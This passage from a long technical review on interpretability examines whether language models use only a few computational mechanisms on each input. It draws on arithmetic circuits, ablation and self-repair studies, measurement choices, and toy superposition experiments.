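They traced the steps in GPT-J. A few attention heads copy both numbers to the last position, MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the sum, and later MLP blocks turn the sum into an answer. The calculation involves many neurons. When only the top 4,587 neurons (1% of the total) were left active and the rest were fixed at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the problems. The inputs to most of these neurons rise and fall regularly with the numbers or their sum, as expected if the neurons read from the circles.

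On this account, thousands of neurons carry out one mechanism, so the result isn't evidence against sparsity. But Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that a model may use this algorithm together with other methods. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and the helix explained less of the behaviour in Llama3.1-8B.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires when the sum is even implements a heuristic in the first account and reads from the circle with two marks in the second. The network uses many mechanisms if each rule counts as one, but only one if the whole algorithm does. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an intermediate account, in which an addition module solves a separate small problem for each circle. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainder when the sum is divided by 2 (0), by 5 (4) and by 10 (4).

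Each circle does a different calculation, so one might call them separate mechanisms. The calculations also overlap, since a number that has remainder 4 when divided by 10 must have remainder 0 when divided by 2 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. But if the model uses all the circles for every addition and none for other text, nothing in the data distinguishes them from a single mechanism. To count them as several, researchers would need inputs on which the model uses some circles but not others.

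Separate paths are easier to see in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, traced the model's calculations using a network that imitates its MLP blocks and is related to the sparse autoencoder. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the sum on one path (about 92) and works out its last digit on another (6 + 9 ends in 5). The model needs both paths to get 95. Because they supply different information, this is a clear case of at least two mechanisms acting on one input.

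The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. One example is when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the year, 1995, is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model therefore uses one general part for many kinds of text, much as in Gibson's operating system. With such reuse, a model needs fewer mechanisms in total and uses each one more often, so a larger share of them is active at once.

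Other examples in the same work involve more paths. When the model has to spell a word from the initials of several others, separate features support each letter, and their effects combine only in the output. Lindsey and colleagues report that in some medical cases the model seems to use many heuristics in parallel. However, their diagrams can't be used to count the mechanisms, because the researchers grouped related features and left out weaker ones, and their tool favours explanations with few active features.

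### Skills that share neurons

If a skill had its own neurons, one could extract it by deleting all the others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this first in small networks. In their artificial task, some input bits select groups of other bits, and the network must compute whether the selected groups contain an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned two families of problems that use different groups.

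The researchers then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family, removing as many as they could while still being able to restore that skill with a little more training. They could often restore some of the other skill too, so the deletions had not cleanly separated the two. The skills were much more entangled in some training runs than in others.

They found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, which they tried to reduce to a model for Python code. They deleted either the neurons that seemed least important for Python or neurons chosen at random. After a moderate amount of further training, both versions performed equally well. The model didn't seem to have one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else.

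Neither experiment shows that many mechanisms act at once. In the capacity argument, circuits also share neurons, so deleting neurons would damage many skills even though only a few circuits are active on any input. Michaud and colleagues themselves think that networks compute sparse features and spread each one over many neurons. The further training also makes the Python result hard to interpret, because it lets the remaining neurons take over the work of the deleted ones.

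They do raise the possibility that a model's general ability comes from one unified algorithm instead of a large collection of specialized circuits. That would be worse for the assumption, because the model would have few mechanisms in total and would use most of them on every input.

### Why removing one part at a time misses others

Most of this evidence depends on ablation, which can hide active mechanisms. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of this, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The paper compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

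For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than its direct effect alone would predict, even though later layers also lose whatever they would have built on it. In one example, after researchers disabled the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP blocks normally lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less when the answer had less support. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

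If a layer adds 10 points to the right answer and later layers restore 7 when it's gone, ablation records a loss of only 3. With a tolerance of 5, the layer would count as idle. That doesn't yet show how many parts were at work beforehand, since several arrangements can hide a part's contribution. In the following invented cases, the right answer scores 10 in the intact network:

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both |
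|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both run, and either is enough | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B is silent unless A fails | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| B cancels 70% of what A adds | 7 | 17 | 7 |

In the first case, both parts are active, but removing them one at a time doesn't reveal either. In the second, ablation understates A's importance, but B is idle on the intact input, so this kind of backup is not evidence for Gibson's view. In the third, both parts are active, and ablation understates A's importance because removing A also leaves B with nothing to cancel.

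The last two cases can look the same if we only delete A and measure B, because B's contribution rises by 7 points in both. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes this point about self-repair research in general. A deletion is a single test, so it can't show whether a component switches on or responds in proportion to a change in its input. Reducing A gradually could distinguish the two cases. With A at half strength, a backup that activates only when A fails would still be inactive, whereas a proportional response would be halfway to its final value. McGrath and colleagues found roughly linear responses across prompts, which fits proportional adjustment, but they didn't vary the strength of the ablation on a single prompt.

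Ablating components together can also reveal backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes a main group of components, then ranks the rest by how much more their removal matters than it did in the intact network. On the task with John and Mary, it recovers the backup heads found by earlier researchers. The paper also proves that measuring single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component unrelated to the task. A low count from single ablations may therefore leave out components that could do the same job if the main ones were removed.

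Such alternatives seem common in factual recall. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 prompts in each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's name. The other layers received activations from a prompt about someone with a different mother tongue, such as Bill Gates. They then searched for a set of layers that was enough to produce "German", but no longer enough if any layer was dropped.

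In LLaMA, these sets averaged about six steps, counting the initial embedding of the name. When the researchers continued the search into deeper layers, they found a different working set for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternatives were longer, averaging 9.5 steps in LLaMA. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could also join the start of one path to the end of the other.

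This is strong evidence that the models have several ways to retrieve a fact. It is weaker evidence that they use them together, because Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the deeper paths retrieve facts in an undisturbed model. Each step is also a whole layer, which may contain many mechanisms or only part of one.

Single ablations can be misleading when many components each contribute a little, even if nothing compensates for the removed component. Suppose 40 heuristics each add half a point to the right answer, giving it 20 points, and it needs more than 15 to win. Removing any one heuristic leaves 19.5, so a researcher who only checks the top answer would conclude that none of the 40 matters. Removing heuristics until one more removal would change the answer would leave 31, although all 40 were adding to the score. The results for Llama3-8B are a milder version of this,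 since the model kept some of its accuracy when a whole type of heuristic was missing.

### Layers that undo each other's work

One recent finding avoids these problems because it doesn't start from an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Contributions from layers further apart showed no such opposition.

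The corrections happen on nearly every token. Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction whenever the similarity fell below −0.1. Across the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, they found an average of 12.4 corrections per token on line breaks and 7.6 on the word "sustainability", but none on the special token that opens a text. Models learn this behaviour during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of the training and had begun to appear by 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction, so the opposition isn't a coincidence.

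They suggest that layers produce candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, the network computes many more features on each input than affect the output. A removed candidate wouldn't count as acting under the definition used here, but the mechanism that removed it could, because the candidate might otherwise have changed the prediction.

We don't yet know how many mechanisms carry out this removal. The researchers found a set of directions in which the next layer cancels changes one for one, which fits a single general operation at least as well as a collection of specialized ones. One such operation per layer would add only about ten mechanisms to a typical token. But if each kind of feature had its own correcting mechanism, and a large share of these acted on every token, the model would be much closer to what Gibson describes.

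## The view that the count depends on the units and the accuracy demanded

The number of mechanisms that carry out the corrections between layers depends partly on how finely one divides them. On the third view, the number acting on a given input is undefined until someone decides what counts as one mechanism, how much error to allow, and what to put in place of a removed part.

### Choosing the units

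Suppose a mechanism reads one direction in a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and the direction has an equal component along every coordinate. To measure how strongly the direction is present, the mechanism multiplies each of the 768 numbers by 1/√768, or about 0.036, and adds up the results. If we count coordinates, the mechanism uses 768 parts. But if we describe the same stream with rotated axes, the first of which points along this direction, the mechanism uses only one.

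Neither description is more accurate, because the rotation doesn't change what the network computes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows this for a network that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. Inserting a rotation O after the first matrix and undoing it before the second changes the intermediate values but not the output, because xW₁OO⁻¹W₂ = xW₁W₂. *ARO* (2026) describes the same symmetry in modern transformers, where applying one rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the model's function unchanged.

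The symmetry breaks when the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The two results differ, so the computation treats these axes differently from others. Such a set of axes is called a privileged basis, and the neurons in an MLP block form one. Aligning features with neurons is useful because ReLU can then set one feature to zero without changing the others.

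The choice of units can greatly change the count. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they counted neurons instead of the coordinates of the MLP block's output. They suggest the neurons' privileged basis is the reason. The architecture doesn't give the residual stream a privileged basis, but *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that one emerges in practice. Earlier work attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

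A privileged basis doesn't settle which units to count, since a neuron may still serve several mechanisms in superposition. Learned units can instead split one mechanism into many. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a latent trained on the small language model Pythia-70m that fires on capitalized words after "of". That latent depends on 169 others from earlier layers, most of which seem to fire on "of" in different contexts. If the method had found a single direction for "of", the count would have been close to one.

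Sometimes the conclusion stays the same when the units change. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their components with transcoders, which imitate a model's MLP blocks using a few active latents. Their components gave the better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy whether they counted active units per module, active units per MLP block, or the total number of weights in the active units. The advantage disappeared when they matched the training objectives, so in this case the objective mattered more than the unit.

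### What replaces a removed part

Zero ablation and mean ablation can lead to different conclusions about whether an attention head matters. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain much of this disagreement by separating two kinds of damage. Removing a part deletes the information it carried about the input, and only this damage shows that the part mattered. The replacement value can also disrupt the rest of the network, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of activations that never arose in training.

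To reduce the misleading effect, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a part's output. They tested this on the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation, and 17.7% of the damage from resampling, which substitutes the part's value on another input. Zero ablation therefore makes the median part look about nine times as important as the best constant does. If the tolerance is set between those two values, the part counts as active under zero ablation but not under the best constant.

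The replacement also affects how small a circuit can be. With circuits of 1,000 connections, the best constants gave an error 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling, so a researcher with a fixed error limit could use a smaller circuit. But the best constants share a weakness with mean ablation, since they preserve whatever a part does identically on every test input.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in testing a circuit's faithfulness, including the size of the units, whether to remove units or the connections between them, and which token positions to affect. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination. They conclude that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the circuit.

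Some measurements depend less on the replacement rule than others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares two ways of finding backup heads under four replacement rules, scoring each from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Removing heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75. Ranking heads by how much more they mattered once the main group was removed scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

### How much error to allow

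Even with fixed units and a fixed replacement, the count can depend heavily on the tolerance. Suppose 10,000 mechanisms all push the output in the same direction, and the k-th most important contributes in proportion to 1/k. The second contributes half as much as the first, and the hundredth contributes a hundredth as much. The sum of the first n contributions is roughly ln n + 0.577, so the share that the top n supply is about

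(ln n + 0.577) / (ln 10,000 + 0.577)

The top 100 mechanisms supply 53% of the total effect, the top 1,000 supply 76% and the top 5,000 supply 93%. Someone satisfied with half the effect would call this network sparse, because 1% of its mechanisms are enough, but reaching 93% takes half of them.

Now compare a network in which 100 mechanisms contribute equally and the other 9,900 contribute nothing. The number of mechanisms required at each tolerance is:

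| Share of the effect that may be missing | Contributions fall as 1/k | Contributions stop after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 50 |
| 20% | about 1,410 | 80 |
| 10% | about 3,760 | 90 |
| 5% | about 6,130 | 95 |
| 1% | about 9,070 | 99 |

At the loosest tolerance, the two networks look similar. At the strictest, one needs over ninety times as many mechanisms as the other.

The count also depends on how error is measured. If the contributions in the 1/k network point in perpendicular directions instead of the same one, the squared error from leaving some out is the sum of their squares, which shrink as 1/k². Keeping the top 100 leaves only 0.6% of the squared error, so the same list of contribution sizes looks very sparse. The squared error can therefore be low even when many small contributions are left out, which would matter if a later part of the network added them together.

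### The curve of error against size

This difference cannot be seen at any single tolerance, so researchers need to measure how the error falls as they keep more mechanisms, starting with the most important. If contributions stop after 100 mechanisms, the error falls in a straight line to zero. The corner at 100 gives the count, and small changes in the tolerance hardly affect it. If contributions fall as 1/k, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens gradually, with no corner. Each tenfold increase in the number of mechanisms removes about another 23.5 percentage points of error, so any stopping point is a matter of choice.

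*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows that the accuracy demanded can change which of two versions of GPT-2 Small needs fewer connections. Elimadi trained the model further in two ways, normally and with adversarial training, which exposes the model to small input changes chosen to do the most harm. Both versions got over 99% of the John-and-Mary prompts right. Elimadi then ranked the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance and kept more and more of them. The normal version needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness, while the adversarially trained one needed 1,000. To reach 95%, the normal version needed 16,000 and the adversarially trained one needed 2,000.

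The normal model is therefore sparser at 70% but far denser at 95%, where it needs about half of all its connections. Elimadi doesn't regard anything below 85% as a working circuit. The numbers are rough because Elimadi tested only a fixed list of sizes, but the gap at 95% is too large for the spacing of that list to explain.

Elimadi also measured how the effect divides among sparse autoencoder latents. In the normal model, 1,612 latents were active at the relevant positions across the prompts. The top 48 accounted for half of the total estimated effect, the top 193 for 80% and the top 343 for 90%. If the kth-largest effect had been proportional to 1/k, those numbers would have been about 30, 330 and 730. The measured effects are more evenly spread among the top latents and then shrink faster, but they have no sharp cutoff. These figures combine many prompts, and the autoencoder allowed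 only 32 active latents per token on average, so they are better evidence of how the effects decline than of how many mechanisms one input uses.

Connections between latents can also have a long tail. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* reports that in ordinary sparse autoencoders, each latent typically depends slightly on many earlier latents, and that these weak connections can add up to a large effect.

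*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It avoids choosing a threshold by scoring the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards finding the parts that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, which also penalizes a circuit that outperforms the full model because it leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

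The area under a faithfulness curve is a single number, so it can hide a crossing between two curves. In Elimadi's comparison, the area was 0.87 for the normal model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, even though the second model needed far fewer connections at high faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues designed their scores to compare methods, and a method that ranks a network's parts badly can make a sparse network look dense. A measured curve therefore gives only an upper limit on how many parts the network needs.

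Even the curve can mislead when it is measured on a single input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit with ten connections may match the full model on one input by chance but behave quite differently on others. Adding connections can then increase the error on that input even as the circuit gets closer to the model overall. Averaging over similar inputs smooths the curve, and comparing all the next-token probabilities instead of one score makes chance matches rarer. But per-input sparsity is a claim about single inputs, so an average can't fully replace the individual counts.

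### A description at variable resolution

Bushnaq and colleagues use causal importance scores that mostly sort components into used and unused. They acknowledge that the real effects lie on a continuous scale, and for future work they propose training a function to give each component a cut-off on each input. The description of an output would include a component once the reader asked for more accuracy than its cut-off. One decomposition could then give a short, simplified account, a longer and more accurate one, or one that recovers the model's full performance. In the 1/k network, the hundredth mechanism would enter the description when the tolerated error fell below about 47%, and the five-thousandth when it fell below about 7%.

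Their reason for wanting this applies even to networks that fit the capacity argument. In the earlier example of 10,000 circuits sharing neurons, the ten active ones are enough for a rough description of the network's output. A more accurate description must include the interference from the inactive ones. Because independent errors add as squares, halving the remaining error would require restoring about three quarters of the inactive circuits, if they were chosen at random. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that such circuits are "*somewhat* involved" in the output, but argue that leaving them out is usually worth the small loss of accuracy.

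Giving each component its own cut-off causes a problem when components cancel. If A adds 5 to a score and B subtracts 5, omitting both leaves the score unchanged, but omitting only B changes it by 5. Unless A and B have the same cut-off, adding components to the description will at some point make it less accurate.

### Whether the claim can still be false

If the count depends on so many choices, the claim of per-input sparsity may seem impossible to refute. Its defenders could respond to a dense result by accepting more error, changing the replacement value or redefining the units until the count fell. Merging the 20 mechanisms in the earlier example can reduce the count to one.

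The objection about tolerance has a good reply. Once the units and the replacement are fixed, the network determines the lowest error achievable with any given number of parts. For example, the prediction that 1% of the mechanisms are enough to bring the error down to 5% is true of the network whose contributions stop after 100, which needs 95 of its 10,000 mechanisms, and false of the 1/k network, which needs about 6,130. People who disagree about the right tolerance can still agree on both results.

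The reply works less well for the units, because there is no natural scale for plotting all the possible ways to divide up a network. In a discussion of *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, which looks for sparse connections between latents, one of the researchers describes the work as a test of whether computation is sparse. A positive result would support the claim, but after a negative one, computation could still be sparse in some other set of units. For a negative result to be informative, researchers would have to fix the units before testing, use the same ones on every input, and report how many there are and how complicated each one is. Bushnaq and colleagues meet part of this standard by limiting each component to a very simple matrix, but they say they still lack a principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

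## Whether small trained networks learn sparse mechanisms

Choosing the units is easier when researchers know in advance what a network has to compute. Researchers design the task for a toy network themselves, so they know how many separate computations the task contains and how many each input requires. They can then check whether training produces anything like the sparse constructions behind the capacity argument.

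### The AND of every pair

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network on a task from the theory, computing the AND of every pair of inputs. Each example has 100 inputs, of which exactly three are 1 and the rest are 0. The inputs feed into a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, and a linear readout turns the neurons' values into 4,950 outputs, one per pair. Both inputs are 1 in three of the pairs, only one is 1 in 291, and both are 0 in 4,656. Newgas weighted the errors so that these three groups counted equally, because otherwise a network could do well by always outputting 0.

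In the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs and has a weight of zero on the rest. In the trained network, by contrast, each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. Neither value is close to zero, so every neuron read every input.

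For any given pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs, and class C has the negative weight on both. Class B1 has the positive weight on input 1 and the negative weight on input 2, and class B2 has the reverse. Suppose each neuron also adds a constant of 0.05, and no other input is present. The neurons then have these values:

| Inputs present | A | B1 | B2 | C | A + C − B1 − B2 |
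|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only input 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only input 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the last column by 4 gives the AND. The zeros in that column don't depend on the exact weights. If only input 1 is present, A and B1 neurons receive the same amount, and so do B2 and C neurons, so their contributions cancel in the readout. If both inputs are present, they contribute 0.2 to A neurons, −0.5 to C neurons and −0.15 to both kinds of B neuron. Without ReLU, these would also cancel in the readout (0.2 − 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0), but ReLU sets the negative totals to zero, leaving only the contribution from A.

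Any other active input adds 0.1 to about three quarters of the neurons in each class and subtracts 0.25 from the rest. Because this affects all four classes equally, it cancels on average whenever the answer should be 0. The readout averages over many neurons to reduce the remaining noise, although class C has only about 60 of the 1,000 neurons.

Every neuron belongs to one of the four classes for every pair, so every neuron contributes to every output. This was true even in networks with at least 4,950 neurons, which could have used a separate neuron for each pair and made no errors. In an earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas suggests that the cause is weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes the sum of the squared weights. This favours spreading a computation over many small weights. A single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty,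 while a hundred weights of 0.01 have the same total but add only 0.01.

Newgas also argues that the dense circuit is more accurate because it averages over more neurons. With s active inputs, m total inputs and d neurons, the dense circuit's squared error is roughly proportional to s²/d, compared with s/(√d log² m) for the sparse construction. The dense circuit should therefore have a lower error in wide layers with few active inputs. This comparison relies on approximations that Newgas didn't prove.

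The network Newgas trained may also be too small for a fair comparison, because the sparse construction would hardly be sparse at that size. In the construction, each neuron connects to a share log² m/√d of the inputs, where m is the number of inputs and d is the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, that share is about 67%, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors. It falls to 2% only with a million neurons.

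It is also unclear how much the first layer learned. When Newgas fixed that layer's weights at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. This fits Hänni and colleagues' proof about random layers. A different readout of the same neurons also gives XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is present, though the network wasn't trained to compute it.

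The dense circuit still works only when few inputs are active at once. Once about ten were active, training began to produce worse solutions, especially in networks with 100 neurons or fewer. One such solution added 0.4 for each active input in the pair, giving 0.8 for both and 0.4 for one. When many other inputs are active, they push most neurons far above or below zero regardless of the pair, so ReLU can no longer separate "both" from "one".

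### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues built a different toy network, the compressed computation model, as a test case for parameter decomposition. On any example, most of its 100 inputs are zero and the rest are between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries x to the output, so the 50 neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

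The simplest solution computes 50 of the ReLUs with one neuron each and ignores the other 50. Ignoring a ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is nonzero, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss and treated all its inputs about equally, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower loss to a side effect of the design. The network represents each input as a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and these directions overlap slightly. The residual connection therefore delivers each input together with traces of the others, typically about 3% of their size. To produce the right output, the neurons have to compute the ReLUs and also cancel the traces. This is equivalent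 to training them on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs.

The extra job probably lowers the loss because M makes some combinations of inputs matter more than others. Suppose a network can reproduce only one of two directions in the output. If both have size 1, dropping either adds 1² = 1 to the loss. If mixing stretches one to 1.2 and shrinks the other to 0.8, dropping the smaller one adds only 0.8² = 0.64. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read and wrote the 50 directions to which M gives the most weight, and made little use of the other 50.

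They also tested the explanation directly. Without M, the network did no better than the simple solution on sparse inputs. As they increased the size of M's entries from zero to about 0.03, the loss fell, and beyond that it rose again. When they removed M from a network trained with it and continued training, the loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution, so the network needed M to keep its advantage, not just to find a better solution during training.

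Shi and colleagues note that these are single runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully work out what the trained network does. But the result without M is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation, because a network that shared its neurons among 100 ReLUs would still have an advantage when the ReLUs were all it had to compute.

### Changing the loss

In a comment on the forum version of that work, Lucius Bushnaq suggested using a training loss that penalizes large errors more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which also removes M, and made each input nonzero 2% of the time, so that two were active on average. They trained the network on the average fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss) instead of the average squared error.

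The network learned only half of the 100 ReLUs with squared error, but learned all of them about equally well with fourth-power error. Its L⁴ loss in the second case was 28 times lower than that of the simple solution. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly across the ReLUs.

They could also explain most of how the network does this. Each input strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, with weights of about 0.34, while its weights to the other neurons are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The readout identifies an input by its set. When the researchers moved the values that one input produced onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. A network rebuilt from just these sets and three other numbers had a loss 13% higher than the original's.

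When inputs share neurons, an active input also sends a weak signal to the outputs of the others. The network limits this by making every output too small, at about 81% of the correct value. It computes 100 functions imprecisely, whereas the simple solution computes 50 exactly.

The exponent matters because one large error and many small ones can have the same sum of squares. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil studied this in a simpler task, where a network stores features in fewer neurons than there are features and recovers them with a linear readout. They found that when exactly one feature is active at a time, arrangements with and without superposition can have the same squared error, and they suspected that this holds in general. There is a short argument that it does. A linear readout from 50 neurons can reproduce at most 50 of the 100 dimensions of the output. If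 all the features are equally common, each missing dimension adds the same amount of squared error, so the total doesn't depend on which ones are missing.

The fourth power breaks the tie. The following table gives the total error over 100 outputs when 50 neurons store 100 features, with the readout scaled to minimize each kind of error:

| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
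| 50 features have a neuron each, 50 are ignored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each neuron stores two features | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Every feature overlaps slightly and equally with all the others | 0.5 | about 0.006 |

The last row is an ideal that a real network can only approach. Squared error did lead to superposition in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, but those networks had a ReLU after the readout, which could remove some of the faint false signals.

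When the loss doesn't favor either sparse or spread-out circuits, other parts of the training setup can determine which kind the network learns. Linda added noise to the inputs of a network that had to run many tiny circuits, and the network used close to the minimum number of neurons per circuit. Newgas used squared error with weight decay, and the circuits spread over every neuron. The tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the contrast makes either result weak evidence about networks in general.

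*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* confirms the effect of the loss in a set of 400 small networks. When networks with 50 neurons and 100 features were trained with L⁴ loss, a linear rule could always identify the active features from the network's code if there were at most four. With 400 neurons and 800 features, the limit was ten. Under squared error, it never exceeded one. However, random, untrained codes already reached three and eight at these two sizes, and the relative advantage of training shrank as the networks grew. The largest networks were trained for the same number of steps as the smallest, so they may have needed longer.

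Sparse codes also appear on other tasks. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson trained a one-layer network to give equal probability to a few chosen words from a large vocabulary. Each word ended up with its own small set of neurons. The network activates all the neurons in the chosen words' sets, and a word gets the top score only if its whole set is active. Occasionally, the chosen words' sets together include every neuron in another word's set, so that word gets a share of the probability too. Gibson hasn't fully explained the network and says there is no evidence that language models do this. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also describes codes that share neurons, in several small networks trained by gradient descent.

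### Recognizing names

Networks can fit many facts into a few neurons without superposition. Two researchers built a network by hand to recognize the names of eight famous athletes, then trained another on the same task. Each network takes a first name and a last name and should output "famous" only if both belong to the same athlete. For example, it should output "famous" for "Peyton Manning" but not for "Peyton Ruth".

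The handmade network has six neurons. Each neuron has a list of four of the athletes, and each athlete is on a different set of three lists. A neuron fires if the first and last names are both on its list, even if they belong to different people. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, which is enough to pass. "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two that list both Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth, so it fails. This is superposition, and it scales well, since 12 neurons would be enough for 64 athletes.

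The trained network also had six neurons, but only a couple of them worked this way. Others formed pairs that compared numbers assigned to the first and last names. For example, Babe might count as +1 and Ruth as −1, while Peyton counts as +2 and Manning as −2. A real athlete's first and last names add up to zero, so neither neuron in the pair fires. "Peyton Ruth" adds up to +1, which activates one neuron, and "Babe Manning" adds up to −1, which activates the other. Whichever neuron fires pushes the network toward rejecting the name.

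One such pair could in principle recognize any number of athletes, as long as no two of them share a first or last name. The researchers also trained networks with only two neurons that found this solution, though they usually had to adjust the training to help. Unlike the handmade network, this solution produces only a yes or no and doesn't preserve which athlete the name belongs to. A language model would need that information to recall the athlete's sport.

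On this task, a network can get eight facts right with two neurons, without using the overlapping codes described in the capacity argument. So a large number of facts per neuron doesn't by itself show that a language model relies on superposition. We would also need to know whether the facts require separate computations or whether one general comparison can handle them all.

### Sparse inputs and busy neurons

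In Newgas's network, a neuron is clearly active if its weights on all three active inputs are positive. With the typical weights, this is true of 0.75³, or 42%, of the neurons, so the network is dense by neuron count. But the weights on the other 97 inputs are all multiplied by zero, so deleting them all at once wouldn't change the output. If all the weights on one input count as one part, only 3% of the parts act. Similarly, in the L⁴ network, two positive inputs are only 2% of the inputs but strongly activate about 11 of the 50 neurons, or 22%.

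Finding dense neurons in a language model therefore wouldn't refute or support per-input sparsity. Two weight values and a random pattern describe almost all of Newgas's layer, so someone could reasonably call it a single mechanism for combining any two inputs. On that description, the layer uses the same mechanism on every input. The pairs are poor candidates for separate mechanisms, because all 99 pairs that include a given input share the weights on that input.

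The 3% is also weak evidence about the effect of training. Newgas chose to have three inputs active, and an untrained network with random weights would leave the same 97% of its input weights unused. Training did determine how many neurons each computation used, which was all of them in Newgas's network and five to seven out of 50 in the L⁴ network. So training can find sparse codes like those in the theory, but it doesn't always do so, even when the inputs are very sparse.

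### From one layer to a language model

Language models share some of the conditions tested in these experiments. They train on cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. In Linda and Phil's smallest networks, cross-entropy produced superposition more consistently than any other loss they tried. Language models also usually train with weight decay, which favours spreading computations out, and their later layers receive noisy inputs, which may favour concentrating them. The toy results can't establish which of these effects is strongest in a large model.

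The bigger limitation is that these networks have only one layer, while in the theory errors build up from layer 2. Newgas's network also receives each input separately and can give each output its own place, whereas a transformer has to write its results back into a crowded residual stream. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a version with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons and found that the errors were still evenly spread, but they didn't check how the network worked. These experiments don't show whether superposition survives several layers, or whether the layers would learn to correct errors as they do in Hänni and colleagues' construction.

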